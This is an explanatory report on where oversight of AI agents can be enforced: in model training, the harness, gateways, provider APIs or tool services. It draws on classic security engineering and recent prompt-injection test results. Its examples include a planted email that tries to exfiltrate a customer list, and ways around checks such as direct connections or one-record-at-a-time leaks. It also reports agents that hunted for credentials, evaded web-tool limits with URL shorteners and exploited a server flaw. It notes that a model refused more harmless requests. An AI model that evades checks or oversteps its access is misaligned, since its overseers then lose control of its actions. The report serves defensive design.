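# Where in the stack should oversight of AI behavior be enforced?

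## Where can an AI system's behavior be checked?

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle payments. Each action passes through several layers of software, together called the stack, before it takes effect. A check on the agent's behavior can be placed at almost any layer, whether in the model itself, on the connection between the model and the rest of the stack, or at the service that sends an email or makes a payment.

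The number of tools available to AI agents has grown fast. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A rising share of those tools change something in the world instead of only reading information.

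### The path of a request

Suppose a company has an AI support agent that reads customer emails, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to $200 and sends replies. A customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund.

The email first reaches the harness, the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The harness combines the company's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the text of the email. It sends them to the provider API, the interface through which the model's developer or host serves the model. The host can add its own checks here on the text going in and coming out. The model then produces either ordinary prose or a tool call, a structured request for an action outside itself. In this case, the tool call consists of the name of the order-lookup tool and an order number.

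No order has changed yet, because the model never runs anything itself. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that other software has to read the model's request and execute it. Here the harness passes the call on, often through a gateway, a server that routes and checks traffic between agents and the models or tools they use. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes how this works in Envoy, a widely used proxy. Envoy streams each request and response to a separate program, which can read it, change it, or answer immediately in place of the destination.

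The tool endpoint sits behind the gateway and is the service, database or program that carries out the call. In this case, the order database finds the lamp and returns the record through the gateway to the harness, which adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. On the second pass the model outputs a call for a $60 refund, on the third a call to send the customer a reply, and on the fourth it finishes. Handling one short email has taken four calls to the provider API and three tool calls.

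A gateway can check only the parts of a tool call that it reads. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a shared format for connecting agents to tools, requires in its July revision that each call sent over the web carry the tool's name in a header, so that gateways can route the call without reading its body. Servers reject a call whose header and body do not match, so a call cannot pass the gateway under one tool's name and run a different tool. But an email's recipient is an argument in the body, so a gateway must still read the body to check where a message is going.

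Some tools run outside the deploying company's harness. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several searches before returning a response. The harness usually receives the record of those actions after they have finished.

### Three families of enforcement

A second email contains a passage asking the agent to send the customer list to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, text planted in material a model reads and meant to make the model follow someone else's instructions.

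Inside the model, training can make the model more likely to treat the passage as part of a letter and continue with the customer's question. A traffic check at a gateway or API can flag the planted text on its way in or block the outgoing message containing the list. At the tool level, whatever request the model sends, the order database can refuse to return more than one customer's records, and the mail service can reject any recipient other than the customer on the ticket.

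Developers also put checks in the harness, just before it executes a tool call. Like a check at the tool, this kind of check examines a named action and its arguments, but it runs on the same machine as the agent and often in the same process.

Whether training counts as enforcement is disputed. Surapani and colleagues hold that it does not. In their account, the model proposes an action and an independent control must authorize it, while training is a first filter that lowers the rate of bad proposals. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) similarly argues that defenses in the model help but "should not carry the authoritative guarantee", which belongs at a control between the agent's tool client and the service behind it. Even so, training has the advantage that it can affect every action the agent proposes, including actions by routes nobody thought to guard,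 because they all start in the model.

### Enforcement points and decision points

An enforcement point is the place where an action goes through or stops, and a decision point is the component that determines whether policy allows the action. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction between the component that computes a decision and the one that enforces it.

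The two may sit in the same program or far apart. NIST compares the pair to an airport checkpoint in its guidance on "zero trust", an approach to security that trusts no user or machine by default. Everyone past the checkpoint, passenger or staff, is treated as trusted, and the checkpoint cannot apply further rules to what happens there. Similarly, a gateway that passes a refund request has no control over what the payments service does with it.

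Separating policy decisions from enforcement lets one decision point serve many enforcement points. The company can write its $200 limit once and have both the gateway and the payments service consult it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends defining policy separately from the points that enforce it, because an AI application has many places where policy must apply.

When several enforcement points consult one decision point, the weak spot is the translation between them. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested a system Shaw had designed with four enforcement points: a wrapper around each tool in the agent's code, a gateway in front of a tool server, a proxy on the network path, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. Shaw compared the other three with the wrapper on every case they could handle, making 1,865 comparisons in each run.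 The decisions matched, apart from one defect.

The defect appeared when a test call requested 10<sup>30</sup> search results under a policy that capped them at 100. Three of the enforcement points forwarded the call to the decision point, which refused it. The policy and the decision point were both correct, but the hook could not encode so large a number and never sent the call to the decision point. Under one setting, the hook refused the call without recording a decision. Under another, it returned no verdict, so nothing stopped the call and only a counter of missing evidence increased.

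### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed the classic standard for an enforcement point, the reference monitor. The study was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a user with legitimate access who writes hostile programs. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

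The list is easiest to picture as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. The support agent's row would have "read" under orders, "refund up to $200" under payments, "reply" under mail, and nothing under the full customer list.

Anderson set three requirements:

- The monitor must be always invoked. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard.
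- It must be tamperproof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough to verify, by analysis and tests that leave no case out. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and that every access really does cross it.

GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, did not meet these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to use a disk or a printer, the program called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor itself could be considered the monitor, but it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely. Several teams hired to break into the system had succeeded.

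A refund cap in the payments service comes close to meeting all three requirements, provided that the service is the only route to the money and the agent cannot edit its code. A large language model fails the third requirement because nobody can test it on every email a stranger might write. Surapani and colleagues make the same objection to relying on training alone. A classifier at the gateway, a model that sorts traffic into allowed and disallowed, has the same problem, even if every message passes through it. The refund cap is easy to verify partly because it only compares the refund amount with 200, but this also means it does not check whether the lamp was broken.

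### Why an agent takes a harmful action

In Claude Code's auto mode, classifiers approve the coding agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

The first reason is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Similarly, the support agent might give an angry customer two $175 refunds for a $350 chair. The second is an honest mistake about what an action affects, as when an agent takes a shared resource for a test copy or refunds the wrong one of two customers named Kim. The third is prompt injection, as in the planted email example. The last is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. At the time of the Claude 4.6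 models, Anthropic's engineers wrote that they did not see this in practice, though they evaluated every release for it.

A fifth source is a user who asks for something harmful. A customer may claim a refund for a parcel that arrived intact, or an employee may request the customer list in order to sell it. Surapani and colleagues include careless and malicious users in their threat model. Anthropic's list excludes this case because, in auto mode, the user's instructions define what the agent may do. A check that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes will not flag an agent that faithfully carries out a dishonest request.

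Anthropic writes that "the defense is to block the action" for all four of the causes it lists. An enforcement point outside the model can do this even if the cause is unknown, but only when the action breaks a rule. Each of the two $175 refunds is under the cap, so the cap would not block either one.

### Five tests for any placement

The same five questions apply to a check anywhere in the stack: what information it receives, what it can stop, what can bypass it, what happens when it fails, and how much overhead it adds.

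Surapani and colleagues show how much a check's placement matters by tracing one attack past several possible locations. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email salary information to an external address. A guard next to the model receives the proposed email and its arguments, but has no record that they came from the invitation unless other software tracks and supplies that information. A wrapper around the email tool receives only the recipient. A gateway at the email service receives a valid credential and an external address, so it must either block all external mail or let this message through. In general, they find that checks closer to the resource have more power to enforce a decision but less context for making it than checks closer to the model.

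The support agent is harder to protect than the calendar assistant because all its customers have external addresses. The mail service can restrict replies to the address on the ticket. But if the attacker wrote the ticket, that rule allows the agent to send the list to the attacker, so the order database has to provide the protection.

A check can prevent an action only if it runs before the action takes effect. One that runs afterward can raise an alarm and perhaps reverse a refund, but it cannot recall an email. A check that judges each call separately also misses harm that builds up over many calls. For example, an agent allowed to look up any single order can assemble the customer list one order at a time. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the literature they reviewed that uses an agent's task to limit what it accumulates this way.

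*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) notes that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through it, and counts 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect. A gateway reads tool requests in full detail, but the harness can bypass it by starting a tool server as a local process, and the agent's code can bypass it by opening a network connection directly. Monitoring in the operating system's kernel catches nearly all of this activity but records none of the content. An enforcement point's coverage is the share of possible paths that cross it, and the security principle of complete mediation requires that all of them do. NIST advises moving checks closer to the resource, which resembles the end-to-end argument in network design.

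Every check will also be out of service at some point, and it will then either let everything through (fail open) or stop everything (fail closed). Operators can configure Envoy to do either, and the system Shaw tested lets the call proceed and raises an alert by default. The sensible choice for the support agent depends on the tool. Customers wait an hour for their money if the refund check fails closed, but a mail check that fails open may let the agent send out the customer list before anyone reads the alert.

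Checks add delay. On one laptop, Shaw measured a median of 39.5 milliseconds per decision for the wrapper and 91.8 for the gateway, or about 0.12 and 0.28 seconds for the three tool calls in the lamp email. No customer would notice that. False stops are a bigger burden, since a person has to deal with each legitimate refund that a check blocks. Upkeep is also a bigger burden than delay, because when the company adds a second mail system, somebody has to remember to put the recipient rule there too.

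## What does security engineering say about where a check belongs?

Security engineers argued about where to put checks long before AI agents existed. Some of their work favors a single checkpoint that all activity must pass through, while other work favors checks at the two ends of a connection, where the programs know what the activity is for. Neither view replaced the other, and most of the reasoning also applies to agents.

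### One guarded passage

The case for sending all requests through a single point rests on complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked. The principle applies during startup, crash recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It also means that reusing saved decisions should be treated with suspicion. Suppose a gateway approves the support agent's access to the order database at nine in the morning and reuses that decision all day. If the company withdraws the permission at ten, the agent keeps its access until someone clears the gateway's memory.

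A single check that every request goes through is easier to get right than twenty separate ones, because engineers can keep it small and inspect all of it. Inspection matters because ordinary use does not expose gaps in protection. A refund tool can process a thousand refunds correctly without anyone discovering that it also accepts another customer's order number, since no honest customer tries one.

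Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its task needs, which limits the damage when a check or a program goes wrong. Designers also prefer to list what a program may do and refuse everything else. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, so somebody complains, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed.

Security engineers also warn against relying too heavily on shared mechanisms. A shared mechanism has to work correctly for all its users, and it can leak information from one user to another. For example, a gateway that carries traffic for a support agent, a payroll agent and a coding agent handles the data of all three.

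Surapani and colleagues apply complete mediation to agents by asking for an authorization decision at each tool call, instead of giving the agent one broad credential when it starts. They include reads as well as writes, which is the right choice for the support agent because a leak of the customer list begins with a read.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues for placing some functions at the two ends of a connection, because they can work completely and correctly only with the knowledge of the applications there. The network between the ends can offer a partial version, which may improve performance but cannot replace the complete one.

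Their main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. Computer A reads the file from its disk, the network carries it in packets, and computer B reassembles them and writes the file to its own disk. The disk may return wrong data, a program may garble the file while copying it in memory, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either machine may crash halfway. A perfect network would remove only one of these threats.

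So the copying program needs its own check. It uses a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. After the transfer, computer B reads the file back from its disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. If it matches the original, the transfer is complete. Otherwise, the program starts again. With this check in place, a perfect network reduces the number of retries but doesn't affect whether the file finally arrives intact.

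A network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time it corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printed listings by hand.

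Checks along the way can still be useful. If a network drops one packet in a hundred, a 100-packet file arrives complete on about 37% of attempts, and a 1,000-packet file on about one attempt in 23,000. A modest repair mechanism in the network makes the transfer practical, though the final checksum is still needed.

The support agent has a similar problem with refunds. If the payments service responds slowly, the harness may time out and resend the $60 refund request. A gateway then receives two well-formed requests, each within the limit. Saltzer and colleagues describe the same problem in networks, where an application's duplicate message looks new to everything below the application. The payments service can recognize the duplicate because it has a record of the first refund.

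The end-to-end argument favors a check at the payments service because the agent, though also an end of the connection, is the component that needs checking. Saltzer and colleagues discuss a comparable case with encryption. They say applications should encrypt their own data, but a network that also encrypts everything guards against a program that deliberately sends out private information. They considered the two kinds of encryption complementary, so even their argument for putting functions at the ends allows for protection in the network when an end misbehaves.

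### The confused deputy

A check at the resource can also fail while working exactly as designed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write to that directory because it recorded usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the request and let the compiler overwrite the billing records, because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

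Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote debugging output on behalf of the user and statistics on behalf of Tymshare, but could not specify to the operating system which authority to use for each write. Adding a check to the compiler would not have helped much. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and the billing file's directory held other sensitive files, so somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

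Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold another for the statistics file. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file and so could not give one to the compiler.

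The support agent is also a deputy, because it acts on strangers' requests with the company's credentials. When the planted email leads the agent to request the customer list, the order database receives a valid credential, just as the operating system did. Surapani and colleagues similarly describe prompt injection as untrusted content that gains a person's authority.

One possible remedy is to use capabilities. When a ticket arrives, the ticketing system could issue a token for that customer's orders before the model reads the email, and the database could accept only that token. The agent might still follow the planted instruction, but it would have no token for anyone else's records, so its reply to the attacker would disclose only the attacker's own orders.

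### What a monitor can enforce

A check usually works by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before it takes a forbidden one, whether the check runs in the middle or at an end. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which policies this method can enforce. The result covers reference monitors, firewalls and most other enforcement mechanisms of the time.

Schneider treats a run of a program as a sequence of steps. Let *p* be the test that a monitor applies to a run. A policy must then meet three conditions:

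- The policy judges each run alone. A program satisfies it exactly when *p* holds for every run the program could produce.
- Later steps cannot redeem a bad beginning. If *p* fails for a partial run, it fails for every longer run that starts the same way.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. Schneider's simplest example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. To enforce this policy, the monitor only needs to track whether the program has read a file.

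The $200 cap lets through two $175 refunds for one chair. A monitor that stores the total refunded on each order would allow the first refund and stop the second, because together they exceed $200. A person could then decide whether the customer should receive the full price.

Monitors of this kind cannot enforce some policies. A rule that every customer with a broken lamp must eventually get a refund does not meet the conditions, because a run without a refund so far can still satisfy the rule later. The monitor can stop an agent, but stopping it does not produce a payment. A deadline of 24 hours turns the rule into a safety property, but the monitor still cannot enforce it, because it cannot stop time from passing. Enforcement would require a mechanism that can add actions, such as a payments service that issues overdue refunds automatically.

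Information flow fails for a different reason. Suppose the agent can read a customer's fraud score and answers a refund request with "We need three more days." The sentence leaks the score only if the agent would have written something else to a customer with a different score, and observing one run isn't enough to tell.

In practice, a monitor can prevent a leak by enforcing a stricter rule, though this also blocks some harmless actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE that records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. One of its example rules blocks a message to an outside recipient if the message depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. In the AgentDojo benchmark, which tests agents against prompt injection, FORGE was about as secure as an existing information-flow defense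 and let agents complete substantially more tasks.

That example rule wouldn't work for the support agent. Every reply answers a stranger's email, goes to an outside address and probably draws on an order record. If the company labels order records as sensitive, the rule blocks all its customer service. A workable rule has to distinguish the customer's own record from everyone else's, so the monitor needs a way to identify whose ticket the agent is handling.

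Several monitors in a row enforce all their policies together, so a company can leave the refund total to the payments service and the recipient rule to the mail service. Their false stops also add up, because any one monitor can block an action. Each rule depends on a complete definition of the action it restricts. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and a ban on sending must cover them all.

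Schneider's limits do not apply to mechanisms that change a program before it runs, such as training a model. Training can make an agent more likely to pay the refunds it owes, which a monitor that can only halt the agent cannot do, but it does not guarantee that the agent will pay them.

### From the firewall to zero trust

Network security has shifted from a single checkpoint at the network boundary toward checks at the endpoints, though it never dropped the boundary check entirely. A traditional firewall filters traffic between an organization's network and the internet. This design treats everyone inside as trusted and anyone outside as potentially hostile.

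By the late 1990s, that assumption was failing. Companies connected partners to their internal networks, employees worked from home, and encryption hid the content of traffic from the firewall. In *Distributed Firewalls*, Bellovin (1999) proposed that administrators keep writing one central policy but have every computer enforce it. Management software would deliver the policy to each machine, and cryptographic certificates would identify the machines to one another wherever they were.

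Bellovin illustrates the difference with email. A traditional firewall lets outside mail reach only a few designated servers, but any inside machine can contact any other inside machine's mail program. If an attacker takes over one inside machine, the firewall does not protect the rest. In the distributed design, each inside machine accepts mail connections only from the designated server, which proves its identity with a certificate.

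The computers at the ends also have information that a firewall lacks. A firewall often cannot distinguish a reply to an earlier request from the start of an attack, but the machine that sent the request can. Without a central chokepoint, one failure also cannot cut off the whole network.

The drawbacks are relevant to checks in an agent's harness, because an agent that can edit files on the machine where its checks run is in a similar position to a user who controls a machine. Such a user can change the machine's policy file, and a user who innocently installs a different web browser may escape rules written for the old one. Bellovin replied that a determined insider can get around a traditional firewall too, and suggested digitally signed policies or enforcement in a tamper-resistant network card.

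Zero trust extended the idea to every request. In its 2020 guidance, NIST says the main weakness of perimeter security is that an attacker who gets past the boundary can move freely inside. Zero trust therefore assumes that an attacker is already present and does not treat a successful login as proof that later requests are valid. The second point is especially useful for agents, because the support agent may be reliable when it starts work and then read a malicious email ten minutes later, with no change in its identity or credentials.

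According to NIST, federal agencies used to enforce largely static policies at large chokepoints because the technology allowed little else and because enforcement there had the most effect for the effort. NIST expects most organizations to use a mixture of perimeter and zero trust security while they modernize. Bellovin likewise described a hybrid in which a traditional firewall protects some machines and others enforce the policy themselves. He presented it as a cheaper option, especially until the necessary encryption became widespread.

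### The cost of opening the traffic

A check between two endpoints can weaken the protection they would otherwise give each other. Companies discovered this when websites began encrypting their traffic with HTTPS and they had to break that encryption to inspect the traffic.

An interception box poses as the website. The company installs a certificate on its employees' computers so that their browsers accept the box. The box decrypts the traffic, inspects it, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site.

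Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, found a way to detect these boxes from the website's side. A browser sends its name and version, and each browser also starts an encrypted connection in a characteristic way. If the two do not match, something has probably intercepted the connection. The researchers applied this test to nearly eight billion connections and found interception in 4.0% of connections to Firefox's update servers, 6.2% of those to a group of shopping sites, and 10.9% of US connections to Cloudflare, which delivers other companies' websites.

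Durumeric and colleagues also tested 12 corporate interception boxes in early 2016. With default settings, 11 exposed connections to known attacks, and five introduced severe flaws, such as accepting invalid certificates. On the shopping sites, they compared connections through corporate boxes with what the employee's own browser would have negotiated. Security was worse for 62.3% of these connections and better for 0.9%. For 58.1%, it was so poor that an attacker on the network path could have decrypted the traffic.

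The study graded encryption but did not measure how much malware the boxes caught, so it shows the drawbacks of inspection without the benefits. Many of the flaws came from outdated software and confusing settings, which better maintenance could fix. But part of the problem comes from where the box is placed. *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that the employee's computer can verify only its connection to the box and has to rely on the box to verify the website.

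A gateway that opens an agent's tool calls creates the same dependence. The payments service receives a connection from the gateway, so it must rely on the gateway to identify the agent unless the call carries the agent's identity in a form the service can verify.

### Context and power on the support agent

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in which checks near the model have more context and checks near the resource have more power. This matches only part of the history, because in the file transfer and in Bellovin's networks, the ends had both more power and more relevant knowledge. With an agent, the relevant knowledge is split. The reason for an action is in the conversation near the model, while the facts about the order, the money and earlier refunds are at the service.

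The table applies this to the planted email and the expensive chair.

| Place of the check | Information available | Planted request for the customer list | Two $175 refunds for one chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider API | The conversation, including the email | Can flag the planted text if a classifier recognizes it | Can notice both refunds if they are in one conversation |
| Harness | The conversation and each tool call before it runs | Can trace the database request back to the email | Can keep a total for the current session |
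| Gateway | The call, its arguments and the agent's credential | Can refuse bulk queries if it reads the arguments | Can keep a total for all calls routed through it |
| Service | The request, the credential and the service's own records | Can refuse any record outside the current ticket, if the request carries proof of the ticket | Can check the order's full refund history |

The service is the best place to stop the second refund, and it can do this without access to the conversation. Protecting the customer list is harder. The order database can block bulk queries by itself, but an agent might request one order at a time, and only the ticket identifies the right order, so the database needs that information from the ticketing system.

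Surapani and colleagues suggest organizing such information into two separate records, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where content came from and where it can flow. They hold that an authorization decision needs both. The first record shows that the company allowed the agent to read the orders of the customer on the ticket, and the second shows that the request for the full list came from a stranger's email.

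A request's origin is not enough to decide whether to allow it, however, because a legitimate refund request for a broken lamp also arrives in a stranger's email. The company has to decide which actions untrusted text may trigger. A $60 refund on the sender's own order might be acceptable, but any access to another customer's data would not be.

Carrying context to the service also adds components that must work correctly. Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's guarantee depends on intercepting every relevant action before it takes effect and accurately recording each action's dependencies. If the harness attaches the wrong ticket number to a call, the database will apply its rule correctly but for the wrong customer.

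### Where the comparison with ordinary programs strains

Hardy's compiler misused its authority, but it still treated file names as data, not as instructions. A language model receives the company's instructions, the customer's email and the results of tool calls as text, and any of that text can influence what the model does next, which makes prompt injection possible.

Ordinary programs sometimes treat data as instructions. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more input into an area of memory than it can hold, and an attacker can often use the excess to make the machine run code the attacker chooses. Bellovin counted buffer overflows in nine of the 13 advisories issued in 1998 by CERT, a center that publishes security warnings. A buffer overflow is a defect that a programmer can find and repair, but a support agent is meant to follow instructions written in ordinary language, so nobody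 can simply remove that ability.

This rules out Tymshare's first repair. Programmers could have the compiler specify which authority it was using because they knew, when they wrote each line, whether it handled statistics or debugging output. An agent asked to specify its authority would base its answer on the same text that misled it. The label has to come from software that recorded the text's origin before the model read it.

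Proof of identity also helps less. Bellovin's certificates and NIST's checks can show that a request comes from the company's support agent, but a request caused by a successful prompt injection comes from that agent too.

Schneider's results carry over to AI agents with the least adjustment, because they assume nothing about how a program chooses its next step. FORGE likewise treats the agent as a component that might attempt anything, but it protects only against behavior that its users can write rules for. Suppose the agent tells a customer with a valid claim that the company never refunds broken lamps. A rule about recipients and records will allow the message, because it goes to the right address and contains nobody else's data.

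## What can training inside the model enforce?

Rules about recipients and records cannot stop a support agent from wrongly telling a customer that the company never refunds broken lamps. Training can make that message less likely by changing what the model tends to write, but an action that training has made very unlikely is still possible.

### How training installs a rule

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. No single parameter holds a rule such as "never send out the customer list", so developers install the rule by adjusting the parameters until text that obeys it is likely in a wide range of situations.

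The most direct method is to train on examples. Developers pair a request for help stealing passwords with a refusal, then adjust the model's parameters to make the refusal more probable. They also need to include harmless requests paired with helpful answers, since a model trained only on refusals may refuse to help a customer who has forgotten a password.

In preference training, a person or another model reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give responses scores that predict these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(a−b)</sup>), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The language model then writes many responses, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the ones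 that score well. Comparisons can teach differences of degree, for example that a refusal with an explanation is better than one without.

In 2022 Anthropic researchers introduced a way to train a model to follow a constitution, a written set of principles. The model drafts a response, critiques it against a principle and revises it, and developers train the model on the revision. The model also judges pairs of responses by the same principles, which replaces many human comparisons. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a later method, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason over its safety specification while it answers.

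Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source, which is called the instruction hierarchy. The model developer's rules usually come first, then those of the company that deploys the model, then the user's requests. Text from web pages, files and tool results comes last and has no authority of its own. Training gives the model conflicting instructions from different levels and rewards it for following the higher one. The model also has to learn to follow lower-level instructions that don't conflict with higher ones, such as a customer's request for a reply in Spanish.

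The ranking depends on the harness labeling each passage with its source. If an order record contains the words "forward the customer list", the model can use the label to identify them as data. The label helps less when the planted passage is in a customer's email, because the customer's real request comes from the same source. The model then has to judge which parts of the email a support agent should act on.

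### Probabilities and permissions

The $200 refund cap blocks a $300 refund every time, whatever the customer wrote. A trained rule can't guarantee that, because the standard way to turn a model's scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Token *i* gets the probability e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup>, where *s* stands for the scores, and an exponential is always positive. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before they pick one, but an attacker can get around that by making the forbidden token more likely.

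Attackers can do this because the scores depend on everything in the model's input, including a stranger's email. Training lowers the probability of a harmful action in situations like those in the training data, and an attacker looks for wording that raises it again. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a model remains open to adversarial prompts if training weakens an unwanted behavior without removing it. Further training can also remove trained refusals from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

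### What training reaches that other checks miss

A rule trained into a model applies wherever the model runs, whether behind a carefully configured gateway or in a quickly written script with no checks.

A trained rule applies to every customer, even those with a good reason to do what it forbids. Companies that want different rules for different customers usually have to add them outside the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

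A trained model can also use the whole conversation when deciding how to act. With the two $175 refunds for one chair, the model has the cap in its instructions and its own first refund in the conversation, so training can teach it that splitting a refund defeats the purpose of the limit. This does not help if the first refund happened in another session.

A refusal is part of the model's ordinary output, so it requires no separate checking step or extra service that could fail. Refusals can still block legitimate work. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

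Training's greatest advantage may be that it can cover cases nobody foresaw. The company is unlikely to write a rule against falsely telling customers that lamps are never refundable, but a model with a strong general tendency toward honesty may avoid saying so anyway. Experiments are needed to measure how far such tendencies carry from one situation to another.

### How often attacks get through

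Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a July 2026 test of how well models resisted prompt injection with and without a separate check on their actions. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic had commissioned, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a data leak, financial fraud or the theft of login details.

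The testers ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in two settings each. One setting let the agent act freely, and the other used the product's own check on the agent's actions, called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex.

| Agent and model | Attack success with no action check | Attack success with the action check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, latest Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
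| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates correspond to 137 and 42 successes in 720 attempts. Claude's 0.09% would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the three models the testers ran in auto mode (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5).

In this test, the choice of model mattered more than the check. Attacks succeeded about 60 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol with its check, Auto-review, turned on as against the Claude models with no check. Auto-review did cut the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two thirds, which is decent evidence that an outer check helps a model with weaker resistance. The test gives very little evidence of how much auto mode, the Claude models' check, adds to a model that already resists well, because almost no attacks were left for it to stop.

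The comparison does not isolate the effect of training either, because the models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at high effort. The attackers had tuned their text against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt it to the tested models. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which lacked the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly afterward.

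The true success rate could be above zero even though all 720 attempts failed. Even if every attempt were independent, a true rate of 0.4% would produce no successes about one time in 18. The ten runs of each scenario are probably not independent, so the number of different scenarios, 72, is a better measure of how much the test covered. An attack method that works in 4% of possible scenarios would have about a 5% chance of working in none of those 72.

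Newer models mostly do well, though the tests are hard to compare. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays OpenAI's October figures, in which GPT-6 Sol followed the instruction hierarchy in 99.99% of direct tests, where the attacker addresses the model, and 97.13% of indirect ones, where the attack is in material the model reads. A support agent that reads strangers' emails is exposed mainly to indirect attacks, for which the failure rate was 2.87%.

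Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, a security company. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it covers. Results from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* are less encouraging. The benchmark tests long business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor works in AI security and designed the benchmark to find attacks that succeed, but many companies want agents for long tasks full of outside documents.

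Resisting a stranger's instructions and refusing a user's harmful request are different skills, and a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared it with, in tests without its extra production safeguards. It also helped with legitimate security work most often. Not every release improves on the last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the results of its standard safety tests as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

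Trained models also take unwanted actions without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around its web tool's limits. In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact, but some involved US government agency websites.

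### What a small failure rate means after many attempts

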